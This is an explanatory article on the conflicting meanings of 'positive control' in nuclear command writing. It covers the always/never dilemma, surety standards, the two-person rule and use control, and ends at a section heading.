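# Conflicting meanings of "positive control" in writing on nuclear weapons and AI

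## The two demands on nuclear command and the word "positive"

"Positive control" is a term from nuclear command, the part of military work that determines who may order the use of nuclear weapons and how the order reaches the crews who hold them. Officials and scholars use the term with at least three meanings, and it now also appears in writing on artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces.

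The meanings of "positive control" differ enough to change what a simple demand requires. An invented example is "AI must not weaken positive control", which would probably meet little opposition. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in the launch of nuclear weapons, and the example sounds like a shorter way of saying that.

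Under the assured-use meaning, positive control is confidence that crews will carry out a valid order to use nuclear weapons, which is an authenticated order from someone entitled to give it. Under the preventive meaning, it is the safeguards that stop unauthorized acts with weapons, codes or related material. Under the bomber-procedure meaning, it is the US procedure by which airborne bombers turned back unless they received a valid order to attack.

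Suppose someone proposes software that holds back any unusual-looking launch order until another officer has examined it. A reader who takes "positive control" to mean assured use will object, because a genuine order may arrive late. A reader who takes it to mean prevention will probably welcome the software. A reader who knows the phrase from the bombers will note that the aircraft return home if the order is held back, as the procedure provides.

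Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment used for warning, making decisions and sending orders. Authentication is the check by which a recipient establishes that an order really comes from the national authority. The United States is modernizing its NC3, and the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) finds that this work has had less attention from scholars and policymakers than the new missiles, submarines and bombers. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that no country is known to have a literal button that fires its missiles. A leader's decision passes down a human chain of command, which must both get a properly authorized order to the launchers and prevent a launch when no such order exists.

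### The always/never dilemma

Those two jobs are hard to do at once. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, called this difficulty the always/never dilemma: nuclear weapons should always work when a valid order arrives, and nobody and nothing should set them off otherwise. In a statement to a US Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), Feaver derives the "always" from deterrence. If adversaries believe that a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable, they have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. A large part of NC3 therefore exists to give the president a workable option even after a devastating attack. The "never" comes from the risk that a single detonation could start an escalation that threatens civilization.

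The "never" demand also serves deterrence. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* argues that a country gains little by complying with a threat if the weapons might go off anyway.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, put it more bluntly in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), writing that the US commands had "been asked to do the impossible". The blogger Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. The commands had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at any time, whether the United States had struck first or had already suffered a nuclear attack. They also had to do this without ever having a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Sagan's "never" is broader than Feaver's here because it includes serious accidents in which nothing detonates.

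The demands conflict because most safeguards require somebody to meet a condition before a weapon will work, and a war may make that impossible. A permissive action link, for example, is a coded lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. It stops a thief from using the weapon, or at least from using it quickly (Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, notes that such locks have only ever offered delay). It also stops a loyal crew if their headquarters was destroyed before it could send the code. Feaver calls the first case "fail safe" and the second "fail impotent", though the weapon stays inert in both. Narang also speaks of a force that "fails deadly", meaning that its crews can still fire after they lose contact with central command.

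Removing the condition moves the trouble to the other side. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, work through the case of predelegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior US commanders held such authority. Predelegation is a cheap answer to a strike on Washington, because the standing instructions take the place of the order that the president can no longer give. It only works, however, if the commander has everything needed to issue a genuine-looking order without help from above, and that rules out a lock whose code sits in Washington. A commander so equipped can make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone further down. What protects the "never" from then on is the commander's integrity.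 (Feaver and Geers treat strict civilian control as a further demand alongside always and never, and so speak of a trilemma.)

Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver describe the reverse trade-off in their chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). Leaders who oversee the mobilization of nuclear forces more closely are better protected against unwanted use, but their forces respond more slowly and their arsenal is more vulnerable to an attack on its weapons or on the leaders themselves.

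Feaver claims only that measures serving one demand *can* compromise the other, and some seem to do so very little. US warheads carry sensors that block a detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin, fall and change of altitude of a real delivery. A bomb dropped on a runway will therefore not explode, and crews with a valid order need no extra message. Even so, Air Force officers and civilians often resisted new safety devices for fear of losing readiness, according to Sagan's *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents.

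Safeguards can also undermine the protection they are meant to provide. Sagan's review argues that each added precaution makes a system more complex and its operators more complacent. In his example, from August 2007, a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its wings. The pilots thought the missiles were conventional, and nobody had checked because each person assumed someone else would. Feaver describes a related "paradox of control," in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

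### Unauthorized, accidental and mistaken use

The "never" covers several different events. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, follows an earlier book by Feaver in separating accidental from unauthorized use. Accidental use is an unintended launch from causes such as careless handling or faulty design. Unauthorized use occurs when military personnel decide to use nuclear weapons without authorization from the civilian leadership. They might do so for their own ends, or a field commander might fire during a crisis because defeat looked certain otherwise. The two also need different remedies, since sensors in the warhead that guard against detonation when a bomb is dropped don't stop an officer from using it without authorization.

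Blair (2014) writes of "accidental, mistaken, or unauthorized use", and the word "mistaken" covers a case that falls under neither of Arceneaux's definitions. Suppose a leader believes a false warning of an incoming attack and orders retaliation. The leader is entitled to give the order, and authentication succeeds because it checks who sent the order, not whether the sender had the facts right. The crews obey, and the result could be the worst outcome of all even though nobody has broken an authorization rule.

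In the United States the president alone can order a launch. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* defends this arrangement against proposals to require several people's authorization. A misled president could therefore give a valid order without anyone else's approval. Feaver does ask whether subordinates would recognize an authentic order as lawful. If the warning system indicated an attack, an order to retaliate would probably not look unlawful to them.

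This route to nuclear use is plausible. The Hudson Institute's *Decision Time* notes that false alarms have occurred, and that the United States and Russia keep forces that they could launch before an incoming attack lands. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) explains that the United States does this so that it can respond before an attack destroys most of its nuclear forces and their command system, and even kills the president. Winnefeld considers this arrangement risky and would prefer an option to delay the response.

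In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational US command computer and caused a false alarm. Lin thinks that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would generate. Only someone with information from beyond the sensors could have recognized the error. This is a conjecture about a hypothetical system, and it is hard to fault if the AI has only sensor data, a premise on which it depends.

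In the two passages that set out the dilemma, Feaver and Sagan say that accidents and unauthorized use must never happen. Neither passage lists a launch on false warning, although Sagan's later review mentions false warning alongside accident and sabotage.

### Two probabilities

Let *a* be the probability of use given a valid order, and *u* the probability of use without a valid order. "Use" means the launch of a missile, a bomber's release of its weapon, or any nuclear detonation, but not a bomber's take-off. The "always" demand requires *a* to be close to 1, and the "never" demand requires *u* to be close to 0.

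| | Use | No use |
|---|---|---|
| Valid order | Crews carry out the order (*a*) | The order fails (1 − *a*) |
| No valid order | Unauthorized or accidental use (*u*) | The weapons stay idle (1 − *u*) |

Each row adds up to 1, but the columns need not, so a device could in principle change *a* or *u* without changing the other. The dilemma arises because, in practice, devices and procedures that raise *a* often raise *u* as well, and those that lower *u* often lower *a*. Suppose that a president's order always gets through, but that the unlocking code reaches the crews in only nine attacks out of ten. The lock then caps *a* at 0.9, however much it lowers *u*.

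Another difference is that *a* applies to a single order, while *u* applies to a period of time, because on a normal day there is no valid order. If *u* is one in a thousand per year (again an invented figure) and the years are independent of one another, it comes to nearly 5% over fifty years.

A mistaken but authorized attack sits in the upper left cell, where it counts as a success. The higher *a* is, the more likely a mistaken order is to take effect. Neither quantity measures the chance that a leader gives such an order.

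The US military estimates something close to *a*. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces. The instruction defines the reliability of "Command and Control Procedures" as the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and take every step needed to commit a weapon. The measurement runs from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon, and a separate figure covers whether the warhead then works. The performance data are classified, but the grading scale for one set of radio links, between airborne command posts and missile silos, is public. On that scale, 99% connectivity over a year is fully satisfactory and anything under 96% is unacceptable. Hayes uses "positive control" to mean the assurance that nuclear weapons will always be available for use, and argues that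 these methods may overstate how reliable the system would be in wartime.

No comparable test yields *u*, so an estimate has to rely heavily on near misses. Bennett counts thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorized detonation in a chapter on the historical risks of nuclear use.

### The ordinary senses of "positive"

Everything in the table can be said without the word "positive", which has several everyday senses and which readers can interpret differently. A positive step can be something a person does rather than leaves undone. Davis (2019) uses the word this way in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, where he urges "positive measures", meaning deliberate steps, against the revival of dangerous Cold War features. "Positive" can also mean certain, as when a witness is positive about a face, or desirable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial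 Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) uses the last sense when it describes part of the institute's work as anticipating the "positive and negative security effects" of new technologies.

These senses do not match the technical meanings. The bomber procedure required an affirmative act, an order to go on, before the crew could attack. That requirement is a barrier to use, so "positive" here describes something that keeps *u* low. The assured-use meaning is closer to certainty, because a commander can be certain that the order will take effect. But certainty fits prevention just as well, since a guard can be certain that nobody has touched the codes. A reader who knows only the ordinary English senses cannot tell from the phrase whether it concerns *a* or *u*.

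Reading "positive" as "desirable" causes a different problem. Writers who use positive control to mean assured use usually pair it with negative control, confidence that nobody will use the weapons without a valid order. Narang presents the balance between the two as a way of managing Feaver's always/never problem. More negative control sounds like a loss to anyone who takes "negative" to mean "bad", though it means a lower *u*. When Arceneaux chose terms for his study of India and Pakistan, he granted that the positive/negative pair had advantages but rejected it as "hardly intuitive" and already in use "with multiple meanings". He cited a 2005 article on South Asia as an example of the pair being misapplied.

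## Positive control as assured use on a valid order

The assured-use meaning is used mainly by scholars and defence analysts. *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (Steinbruner, 1986), published in a volume on the medical implications of nuclear war, states it clearly. It describes nuclear command as a management problem with two competing objectives. The dominant objective in peacetime is to prevent the unauthorized use of even a single weapon, which outside observers call negative control. The other, positive control, is to ensure that someone can authorize a military mission and "that authoritative orders will be carried out". Steinbruner argues that armed forces need positive control because, if a force kept all its peacetime restraints, an enemy could defeat it just by destroying its central command.

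This definition is wider than the probability *a*, which assumes a valid order has been given. If an attack kills everyone entitled to give the order, the planned retaliation won't happen, even though *a* is unchanged. Let *g* be the probability that someone entitled to order retaliation survives, learns of the attack and can give the order. The chance of retaliation, where the leadership would want it, is *g* × *a*. If *g* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.95 (both invented), the product is 0.76. Flawless crews and radios would raise *a* to 1, but the product only to 0.8.

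Steinbruner thought the command system was the weak point. He cites estimates that 1 to 5 percent of the American or Soviet arsenal would have been enough to incapacitate the other side's command, although many individual weapons would have survived. Davis is more reassuring about the same years, reporting that the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the United States could still retaliate massively after a Soviet first strike. The two judgments are compatible because Steinbruner doubted that *coherent* management would survive, and Davis allows that the retaliation might have been less coherent and effective.

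### Who introduced the pair

It is unknown who first paired the terms "positive control" and "negative control". Steinbruner does not claim to have coined the pair. He attributes "negative control" to observers outside the military and adds that it was not standard usage inside. The term was therefore already in use by 1986, so Peter Feaver cannot have introduced it in his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) or in his article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, which appeared the following winter.

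It is less clear whether Feaver himself uses the term "positive control". Arceneaux cites pages 7 to 12 of *Guarding the Guardians* for a discussion of "assertive/delegative versus negative/positive control", so Feaver very probably discusses the negative/positive pair. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show whether he adopted the pair or only compared it with terms he preferred. The second seems likelier, because Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, cites nearly the same pages for Feaver's definitions of assertive control, in which political leaders keep a tight hold on the weapons and the decisions, and delegative control, in which commanders in the field have both. In his Senate statement, Feaver (2017) describes the "always" demand as a need for "high assurance" of a credible strike capability.

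Narang cites *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987), edited by Steinbruner, Ashton Carter and Charles Zraket, for the positive/negative pair. Arceneaux names Jordan Seng as a later promoter of the terms, which Seng argued for in a 1997 article on the command systems of small nuclear states.

Paul Bracken and Bruce Blair, two other Cold War authorities on command, are possible sources for the distinction between positive and negative control, but little evidence points to them. Bracken's 1983 book, as quoted by Arceneaux, defines command and control as the facilities, people, procedures and information that a commander uses to plan, direct and control operations. That definition does not divide control into positive and negative. Bracken's later paper for the Nautilus Institute, *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, uses the phrase "the delegated flow of launch authority". Blair was a former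 missile launch officer whose *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) examined, according to Davis, weaknesses in early warning, command procedures and security. Arceneaux, Narang and Davis do not cite Blair or Bracken for the distinction.

The Air Force was already using the phrase "positive control" before analysts contrasted it with "negative control" and gave it a new meaning. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, dates President Eisenhower's approval of the bomber system called "Positive Control" to 1958.

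### What makes use more certain, and how it can go wrong

In a paper for the Nautilus Institute, Harvey describes the steps in the US system for ordering the use of nuclear weapons. Officials first characterize the attack, and the president confers with senior advisers. An authenticated message then carries the decision to the forces, and commanders must keep control of any forces that survive. An attack or a technical fault can interrupt this sequence at any point, and each of the usual remedies protects a different part of it.

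Command posts that can survive an attack mainly raise *g*. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* describes how the United States built national and worldwide military command systems during the 1960s to direct a growing force of missiles, submarines and bombers. But a reserve post is useful only if crews believe its orders, so its staff need the same authentication material as the main headquarters. They could misuse that material, just as a commander with predelegated authority could. Two posts that lost touch with each other might also both conclude that they were in charge.

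Extra communication routes raise *a*, because one of them may still work when the others have failed. How far they also raise *u* depends on the rule by which crews accept an order. Take three independent routes, each with an 80% chance of delivering a genuine order in wartime and a one in a thousand chance per year of delivering a forgery that passes authentication. (All these figures are invented.)

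| Crews act on a message that arrives by | Genuine order gets through | Crews accept a forgery, per year |
|---|---|---|
| any one route | 99.2% | about 3 in 1,000 |
| at least two of the three | 89.6% | about 3 in 1,000,000 |

The first rule favours the "always" demand and the second the "never" demand, although both use the same equipment. The table probably makes both rules look more reliable than they would be, because real routes are unlikely to be independent. One attack could cut several routes, and one stolen code might work on all of them. Davis wants designers to give redundancy more weight than cost-effectiveness and to avoid such "common-mode failures", in which a single cause disables every backup.

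A valid launch order is useless if the launch centre that should carry it out has been destroyed. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls being in an underground centre in Montana when the Pentagon told him and one crewmate to get ready to fire dozens of missiles. An enemy who destroyed that centre could have put all those missiles out of action, unless someone elsewhere could launch them. An aircraft fitted with launch equipment is harder to hit, but it adds another crew that can launch the same missiles. Engineers could make the aircraft's commands work only when the missiles have lost contact with the ground, but then a severed cable would remove that barrier even without an attack.

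Predelegation, the remaining remedy, can give commanders the authority to fire, the physical ability to fire, or both, and Narang is chiefly concerned with physical ability. Pakistan probably keeps tight central control in peacetime, with its weapons in storage and at least partly disassembled. If India mobilized its army, he expects Pakistan to assemble its Nasr short-range battlefield missiles and send them out with few or no physical locks. The crews would still nominally need permission from the national command. If communications failed, however, each brigadier might have to decide alone whether the Indian advance threatened the state's existence, and Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one. If each of ten brigadiers independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of firing without authority, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10%.

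Firing counts toward *a* if the commander holds advance authority and its conditions are met, and toward *u* if the commander has only the ability to fire. The distinction may matter little to deterrence. Narang suggests that the danger of unauthorized use could itself discourage an invasion, because India could not be sure that anyone in Islamabad could still stop the batteries from firing.

Davis would rule out delegation except under high alert, though he mentions a variant that would allow it for missile submarine commanders during serious tension with a major nuclear power. Submarines are a special case because they can be out of contact for innocent reasons. Narang says British crews carry everything they need to launch, as American crews did during the Cold War. He reads this as a sign of great confidence in those crews and their procedures. Relying on them is also a continuing risk,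 which he acknowledges when he names complacency as the typical failing of states that delegate in peacetime.

Commanders tend to take such measures in a crisis, when leaders are least able to follow the consequences. Steinbruner expected alert procedures to shift the balance from negative toward positive control, but only partly by design, because so much would depend on individual weapons commanders. His example is the US alert of October 1973, during the war in the Middle East. The officials who ordered it meant it as a diplomatic signal and believed they could keep it secret from the public, though no alert of American forces could stay hidden. The episode did no harm and, Steinbruner concedes, may even have helped. It is fair evidence that leaders can misunderstand the alerts they order, but it does not show that alerts lead to unauthorized nuclear use. A paper on vulnerable command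 systems from the Institute for Security and Technology (2019) does warn that a country's efforts to protect a threatened arsenal could end in accidental or unauthorized nuclear war.

Greater assurance can also make a country safer. A leader who trusts that an order will still work later has less reason to act on an uncertain warning. Blair bases his proposals on this point. He would remove first use and launch on warning from the president's options and build a command system robust enough for retaliation after an attack. Davis likewise thinks that a response to a surprise attack could reasonably wait many hours, provided the presidency keeps control throughout. Better command posts would then reduce the chance of a mistaken order and could make early delegation unnecessary.

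How a country seeks assurance therefore matters. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* responds to a proposal by some analysts that operators train for surprise attacks. It warns that such training might tilt release procedures toward "always" and make an unnecessary nuclear war more likely. Drilling people to respond faster does not help the command system survive an attack, so it gives leaders no extra time to check whether a warning is real.

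### Whether the pair is worth its trouble

The best argument for this use of "positive control" is that it names a failure that is missing from discussions of safety. If safety means avoiding accidents, theft and unauthorized launches, an arsenal that can never fire is perfectly safe. A country whose only set of launch codes burned in a fire would have an excellent record on *u* but no working deterrent. Most people would call a weapon fired without orders "out of control". Fewer would say that of a missile crew waiting for an order nobody can send, but the government has lost control of that crew too.

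The pair's other attraction is that anyone who has to report on both kinds of control will find it harder to present a gain in one as having no downside. Someone who reports that a new lock lowers *u* would also have to say how it affects *a*. Arceneaux preferred other terms but granted that this pair brings out the tension between central leaders and the people who hold the weapons.

The US Department of Defense, however, lists both tasks for its nuclear command system without calling either positive or negative. The system must ensure authorized use "under all threats and scenarios" and guard against accidental or unauthorized access. The list also includes the termination of nuclear operations, which can easily be overlooked when control is divided into positive and negative. An order to stop is also an authoritative order, so positive control by Steinbruner's definition should cover it.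 A battery that can fire after losing contact is more likely to be used, but it is less likely to receive an order to cease fire.

The obvious complaint about the pair is still that "positive" suggests something good in everyday speech. An official who asks for "more positive control" seems to be asking for an improvement, when the request might mean giving more crews live weapons. Defenders can reply that this is a technical convention and that people cope with such conventions all the time, as doctors do when they call a cancer test "positive" even though the result is bad news.

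The reply works where readers share the convention, as doctors do with "positive test", but nuclear specialists meet several meanings of "positive control". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* says the goal for the US stockpile is weapons that are "safe, secure, and under positive control", a phrase that a reader who knew only Steinbruner could easily misread. The convention works best when a writer uses both "positive" and "negative". When Harvey writes that the US system must assure "positive and negative control" even under the stress of a nuclear crisis, the second adjective makes it much more likely that the first refers to assured use.

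### The pair in work on newer nuclear states

Later studies of countries with smaller arsenals, where the command system is often young and a few strikes might destroy the leadership, also pair positive with negative control. Mian (2012) has a section headed "Positive and Negative Control" in a chapter on India and Pakistan that deals with the difficulty of ensuring that weapons are used only when leaders intend it. Davis mentions a 2007 paper by Jerome Conley that treats the reform of nuclear command as adjusting the balance between positive and negative controls. The plural "controls" shifts the meaning somewhat, from a state of confidence to a set of devices and rules that an engineer can add or remove.

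Narang goes furthest in tying the pair to Feaver's categories. He classes states that favour negative control as assertive and those that favour positive control as delegative. The match is loose, because positive and negative control describe what a government can be confident of, while Feaver's categories describe who is able to fire. For example, Narang writes that China appears to keep warheads apart from missiles and to withhold the ability to launch until its leaders give the order, which is about as assertive as a nuclear state can be. Yet he also groups China with the states whose command systems are strong enough to maintain both positive and negative control throughout a conflict. China's system may turn out not to be strong enough, as nobody can fully test such a system in advance, but the combination is at least possible. A state with a robust command system may be able to have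 a good deal of both kinds of control, while a state with a weaker system has to choose between them.

Narang's wording also shifts on who has the control. At one point states worry about their ability to "maintain positive control" in a war, so the government has it. At another, the government removes the locks and positive control is "ceded to the users", so the crew has it. In Pakistan's case, the two senses can give different answers. The crew of a Nasr battery with no locks and no radio contact would have positive control in the second sense, because it could fire. In Steinbruner's terms, the government would have lost positive control, because no order could reach the crew.

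Both Narang and Arceneaux came to think that a fixed label for each country was the larger problem. Every state must eventually give its crews the ability to fire, so both scholars ask when it does. Arceneaux's later classification keeps Feaver's assertive and delegative types, which he calls the most widely accepted approach, and adds a "conditional" type for states that hand over the ability early in a crisis. Narang puts Pakistan and North Korea in much the same position. For such states, an estimate of *u* from quiet years would be a poor guide to its value in the first days of a war.

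## Positive control as prevention of unauthorized acts

In US military rules, the adjective "positive" mostly describes the work that scholars call negative control, which is stopping anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a valid order. These rules belong to surety, the military's collective word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, and they rest on four standards. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) opens each standard with the words "There shall be positive measures". The measures must:

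1. keep a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion if it is in an accident or a crew jettisons it;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon, unless war orders or a competent authority call for it;
3. prevent the same steps from happening inadvertently, both in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones, such as a crash or a lightning strike;
4. ensure adequate security.

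All four are about keeping *u*, the probability of use without a valid order, close to 0. None of them requires a weapon to work when the president orders its use.

The newest version, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), is even more clearly preventive. Its reworded fourth standard aims to prevent unauthorized access or actions "by physical or digital means" that could lead to the loss of a weapon or its unauthorized launch. All four standards now begin with "prevent", which the Department defines as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur. The instruction delays any change to the standards until the Department and the military services have revised the rules that implement them.

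Because of its exception, the second standard does not forbid the mistaken attack discussed earlier. A president who orders retaliation on a false warning is still a competent authority.

### What counts as a positive measure

The Department of Defense defines positive measures as the procedures, administrative actions, safeguards and design features that exist "expressly for the purpose" of ensuring security, safety and control. A coded lock on a missile is a positive measure. A failed guidance computer can also stop the missile from firing, but it is not a positive measure, because nobody designed the fault as a protection or inspects it to make sure it lasts. "Positive" thus seems to mean "deliberate", one of its everyday senses, and does not indicate whether a valid order will succeed.

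Some of these measures are inside the warhead. The Department of Defense's handbook describes a barrier that keeps stray electrical energy away from the parts needed for a detonation. Switches called stronglinks let power through only after they receive a particular pattern of pulses, which lightning or static electricity is extremely unlikely to reproduce. One of the patterns signals human intent. Designers are not allowed to store that pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The warhead also contains weaklinks, parts that it needs to detonate and that fail in a fire before the stronglinks do.

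There is a number for the part of *u* that comes from this kind of accident. The Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million. Suppose 5,000 warheads (a round number for illustration) all sat exactly at the first limit and failed independently. The chance of at least one such detonation over their lifetimes would be about five in a million. But these are design limits, and they apply to malfunctions. They don't cover deliberate misuse by a person with the right codes, which may well account for the larger part of *u*.

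A positive measure need not involve a person. Some weapons have an active protection system, which automatically destroys critical components when it senses an attempt to reach them. A command disablement system also makes a warhead inoperable, but a person has to start it. The automatic system still works if thieves have overpowered the guards, but a false alarm could ruin a sound weapon before anyone could intervene. This would lower *a*, the probability of use given a valid order.

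### The two-person rule

Other positive measures govern people, and the best known is the two-person rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last amended in 2021, requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon or designated components, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. They must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task and understand its safety and security requirements. A guard who knows nothing about warhead maintenance therefore can't serve as the second person while a technician works on a warhead.

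The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required both members of a team to be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people through a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and then keeps them under review. Both members also had to be trained in nuclear surety, know the surety requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and be designated to perform that task.

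The rule applied in "no-lone zones", areas where at least two authorized people had to be present during any task. A violation occurred when a lone person in such a zone had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component, even if the person touched nothing. A brief lapse that gave nobody such an opportunity was not a violation. On a team of three or more, one member could go into a lavatory inside the zone, provided that the lavatory gave no access to the weapon and the others knew where their colleague was.

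Several provisions made the rule harder to evade. The U.S. Air Force did not let the people who controlled entry to a zone form a team with someone inside it, or let two people with only interim certification form a team. The Department of Defense now bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information from a team that may have access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 covers the vulnerability of weapons to a deliberate unauthorized detonation, including ways to bypass their protections. The bar probably exists because someone who knew such a method might be able to use it without alerting a partner trained to notice ordinary mistakes.

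The second person's value depends mostly on their ability to notice tampering. Suppose that one authorized person in 10,000 (an invented figure) would tamper with a weapon if given the chance. If tampering required two people to agree, and their intentions were independent, the risk for a given pair would be one in 100 million. But the rule requires only that the second person be present and competent. Suppose that a partner catches and stops 95% of attempts. Either member of the pair could be the one who tampers, so the risk is about 2 × 1/10,000 × 0.05, or one in 100,000, which is a tenth of the risk of leaving one person alone. Each additional person is a possible saboteur as well as a witness, which helps explain why the Department of Defense pairs the rule with another that keeps the total number of people in an operation to the minimum.

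A mechanism with two keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both, would give stronger protection than the two-person rule. It would work even if the partner had fallen asleep, whereas the rule works only if the partner notices the wrong act and responds. The U.S. Air Force therefore told team members to take "immediate, positive steps" to stop an incorrect procedure or unauthorized act, again using "positive" in its everyday sense.

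The rule can also be suspended in an emergency. The U.S. Air Force allowed exceptions when there was an immediate threat to the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon, but not for exercises of war plans. Even in an emergency, however, the Department of Defense forbids crews to expend a nuclear weapon until they receive a properly authenticated order releasing it. A crew may have to jettison a weapon to save an aircraft, but the first surety standard is meant to prevent a jettisoned weapon from exploding.

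### Positive control material

Preventing unauthorized acts requires protecting both the weapons and anything a valid order depends on that someone could steal or copy. The security glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has an entry for *positive control material*, with a definition taken from a 2015 glossary for national security systems. This generic term covers sealed authenticator systems, permissive action links, coded switch systems, positive enable systems, and documents, materials or devices for nuclear command and control. A sealed authenticator is a protected code that lets a recipient check whether an order is genuine. A positive enable system, as the Department of Defense describes it, requires specific coded inputs before an intercontinental missile can launch.

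NIST's related entry defines *two-person control* as the continuous surveillance and control of *material* by at least two authorized individuals. Each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures and be familiar with the security requirements. The required competence is nearly the same as in the two-person rule for weapons. Taken literally, the presence requirement is stricter, because surveillance must be continuous "at all times", while the Air Force rule allowed short gaps that gave nobody a chance to tamper.

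"Positive control material" is the clearest case of official wording that a reader could take either way. Locking the material in a safe and having a second person watch it mainly keeps it away from people who could use it to forge an order. These precautions do little to help an order get through. Someone who knows Steinbruner's definition might still take the name to mean equipment for making sure that weapons get used. That would be partly right, because a crew whose authenticators burned could not confirm a genuine order.

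### Use control

The official term "use control" covers both demands of the always/never dilemma. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines it as the positive measures that "allow" authorized use of nuclear weapons and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. The first task concerns *a* and the second concerns *u*. The 2014 manual and the department's 2024 instruction define the term with almost the same wording.

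"Delay" is a realistic word, since a coded lock mainly gives guards time to recover a stolen weapon. "Allow" is harder to interpret. The Department of Defense writes that devices such as permissive action links delay unauthorized acts "while facilitating authorized use", but a crew could fire a weapon without a lock at least as easily as one with a lock. The claim makes more sense when locks are compared with another use-control method in the same manual, in which custodians remove a critical component and store it separately until an order arrives. Sending a code is presumably faster than fetching and installing a component. If officials would never agree to leave a weapon ready without some safeguard, a lock can make authorized use quicker than separate storage would.

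Official language outside use control is also less about prevention than the four standards suggest. In its Air Force doctrine of December 2020, the Department of Defense describes positive measures that ensure the *reliability* of weapon systems and personnel "to accomplish the mission". The doctrine calls the always/never dilemma the "usability paradox" and requires safety rules to permit timely use when ordered and prevent unauthorized use.

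In that doctrine, "surety" covers safety, security and reliability, whereas in the handbook it covers safety, security and control. The Department of Defense acknowledges in a footnote to the handbook that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition. The department's formal definition from 2024 requires surety to prevent both unauthorized detonations and any "degradation of weapon effectiveness". A warhead that stopped working in storage would therefore be a surety problem even if no one could steal it.

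In US rules, "positive" describes a deliberate measure, and the rest of the sentence shows what the measure is for. The measures in the standards are preventive, but those in use control also allow authorized use, so "positive" is not simply another word for "preventive".

### Where "positive control" itself appears

The four standards refer to positive *measures*, and the glossaries of the 2014 manual and the 2024 instruction define that term. Neither glossary defines "positive control", although the phrase occurs in both documents. The table lists some official uses of the phrase and the meaning each context suggests.

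| Document | Use of "positive control" | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 1996 | Use-control features must ensure it without reducing safety | Prevention, perhaps together with authorized use |
| Department of Defense, 1996, and Department of Defense, 2014 | The requirement to maintain it stays the same in war | Custody until a valid order arrives |
| Department of Defense, 2014 | Couriers' receipts ensure it when weapons change hands in transit | Custody |
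| Department of Defense, 2020 | Weapons must be safe, secure and under it | A general label for control |
| Department of Defense, 2024 | Its absence helps to define unauthorized access | Supervision of people near a weapon |

The second row is almost the reverse of what Steinbruner wrote. He expected an alert to shift the balance from negative toward positive control, as commanders gained more freedom to act. The Department of Defense holds that the requirement for positive control "does not change" during heightened readiness or war. The same passage describes the custody of nuclear weapons that US units hold in some NATO countries for allied aircraft to carry. The US unit keeps each weapon until valid orders authorizing its release have come through both the NATO and the US chains of command. A reader using Steinbruner's definition would take this passage as a promise that orders will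 get through, but it is mainly an instruction not to hand over the weapons early.

The 2024 use is the least clear. According to the Department of Defense, a person's presence in the exclusion area around a weapon counts as unauthorized access "in the absence of positive control and preventive measures". Under the 2014 manual, someone near a weapon does not have access if an escort or guard is present, so positive control may mean that someone is watching the visitor. The drafters also listed preventive measures separately, which would be redundant if positive control meant prevention. They may have intended a distinction, or they may have used two terms for the same thing, as drafters of regulations often do.

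### Custody and the flight of 2007

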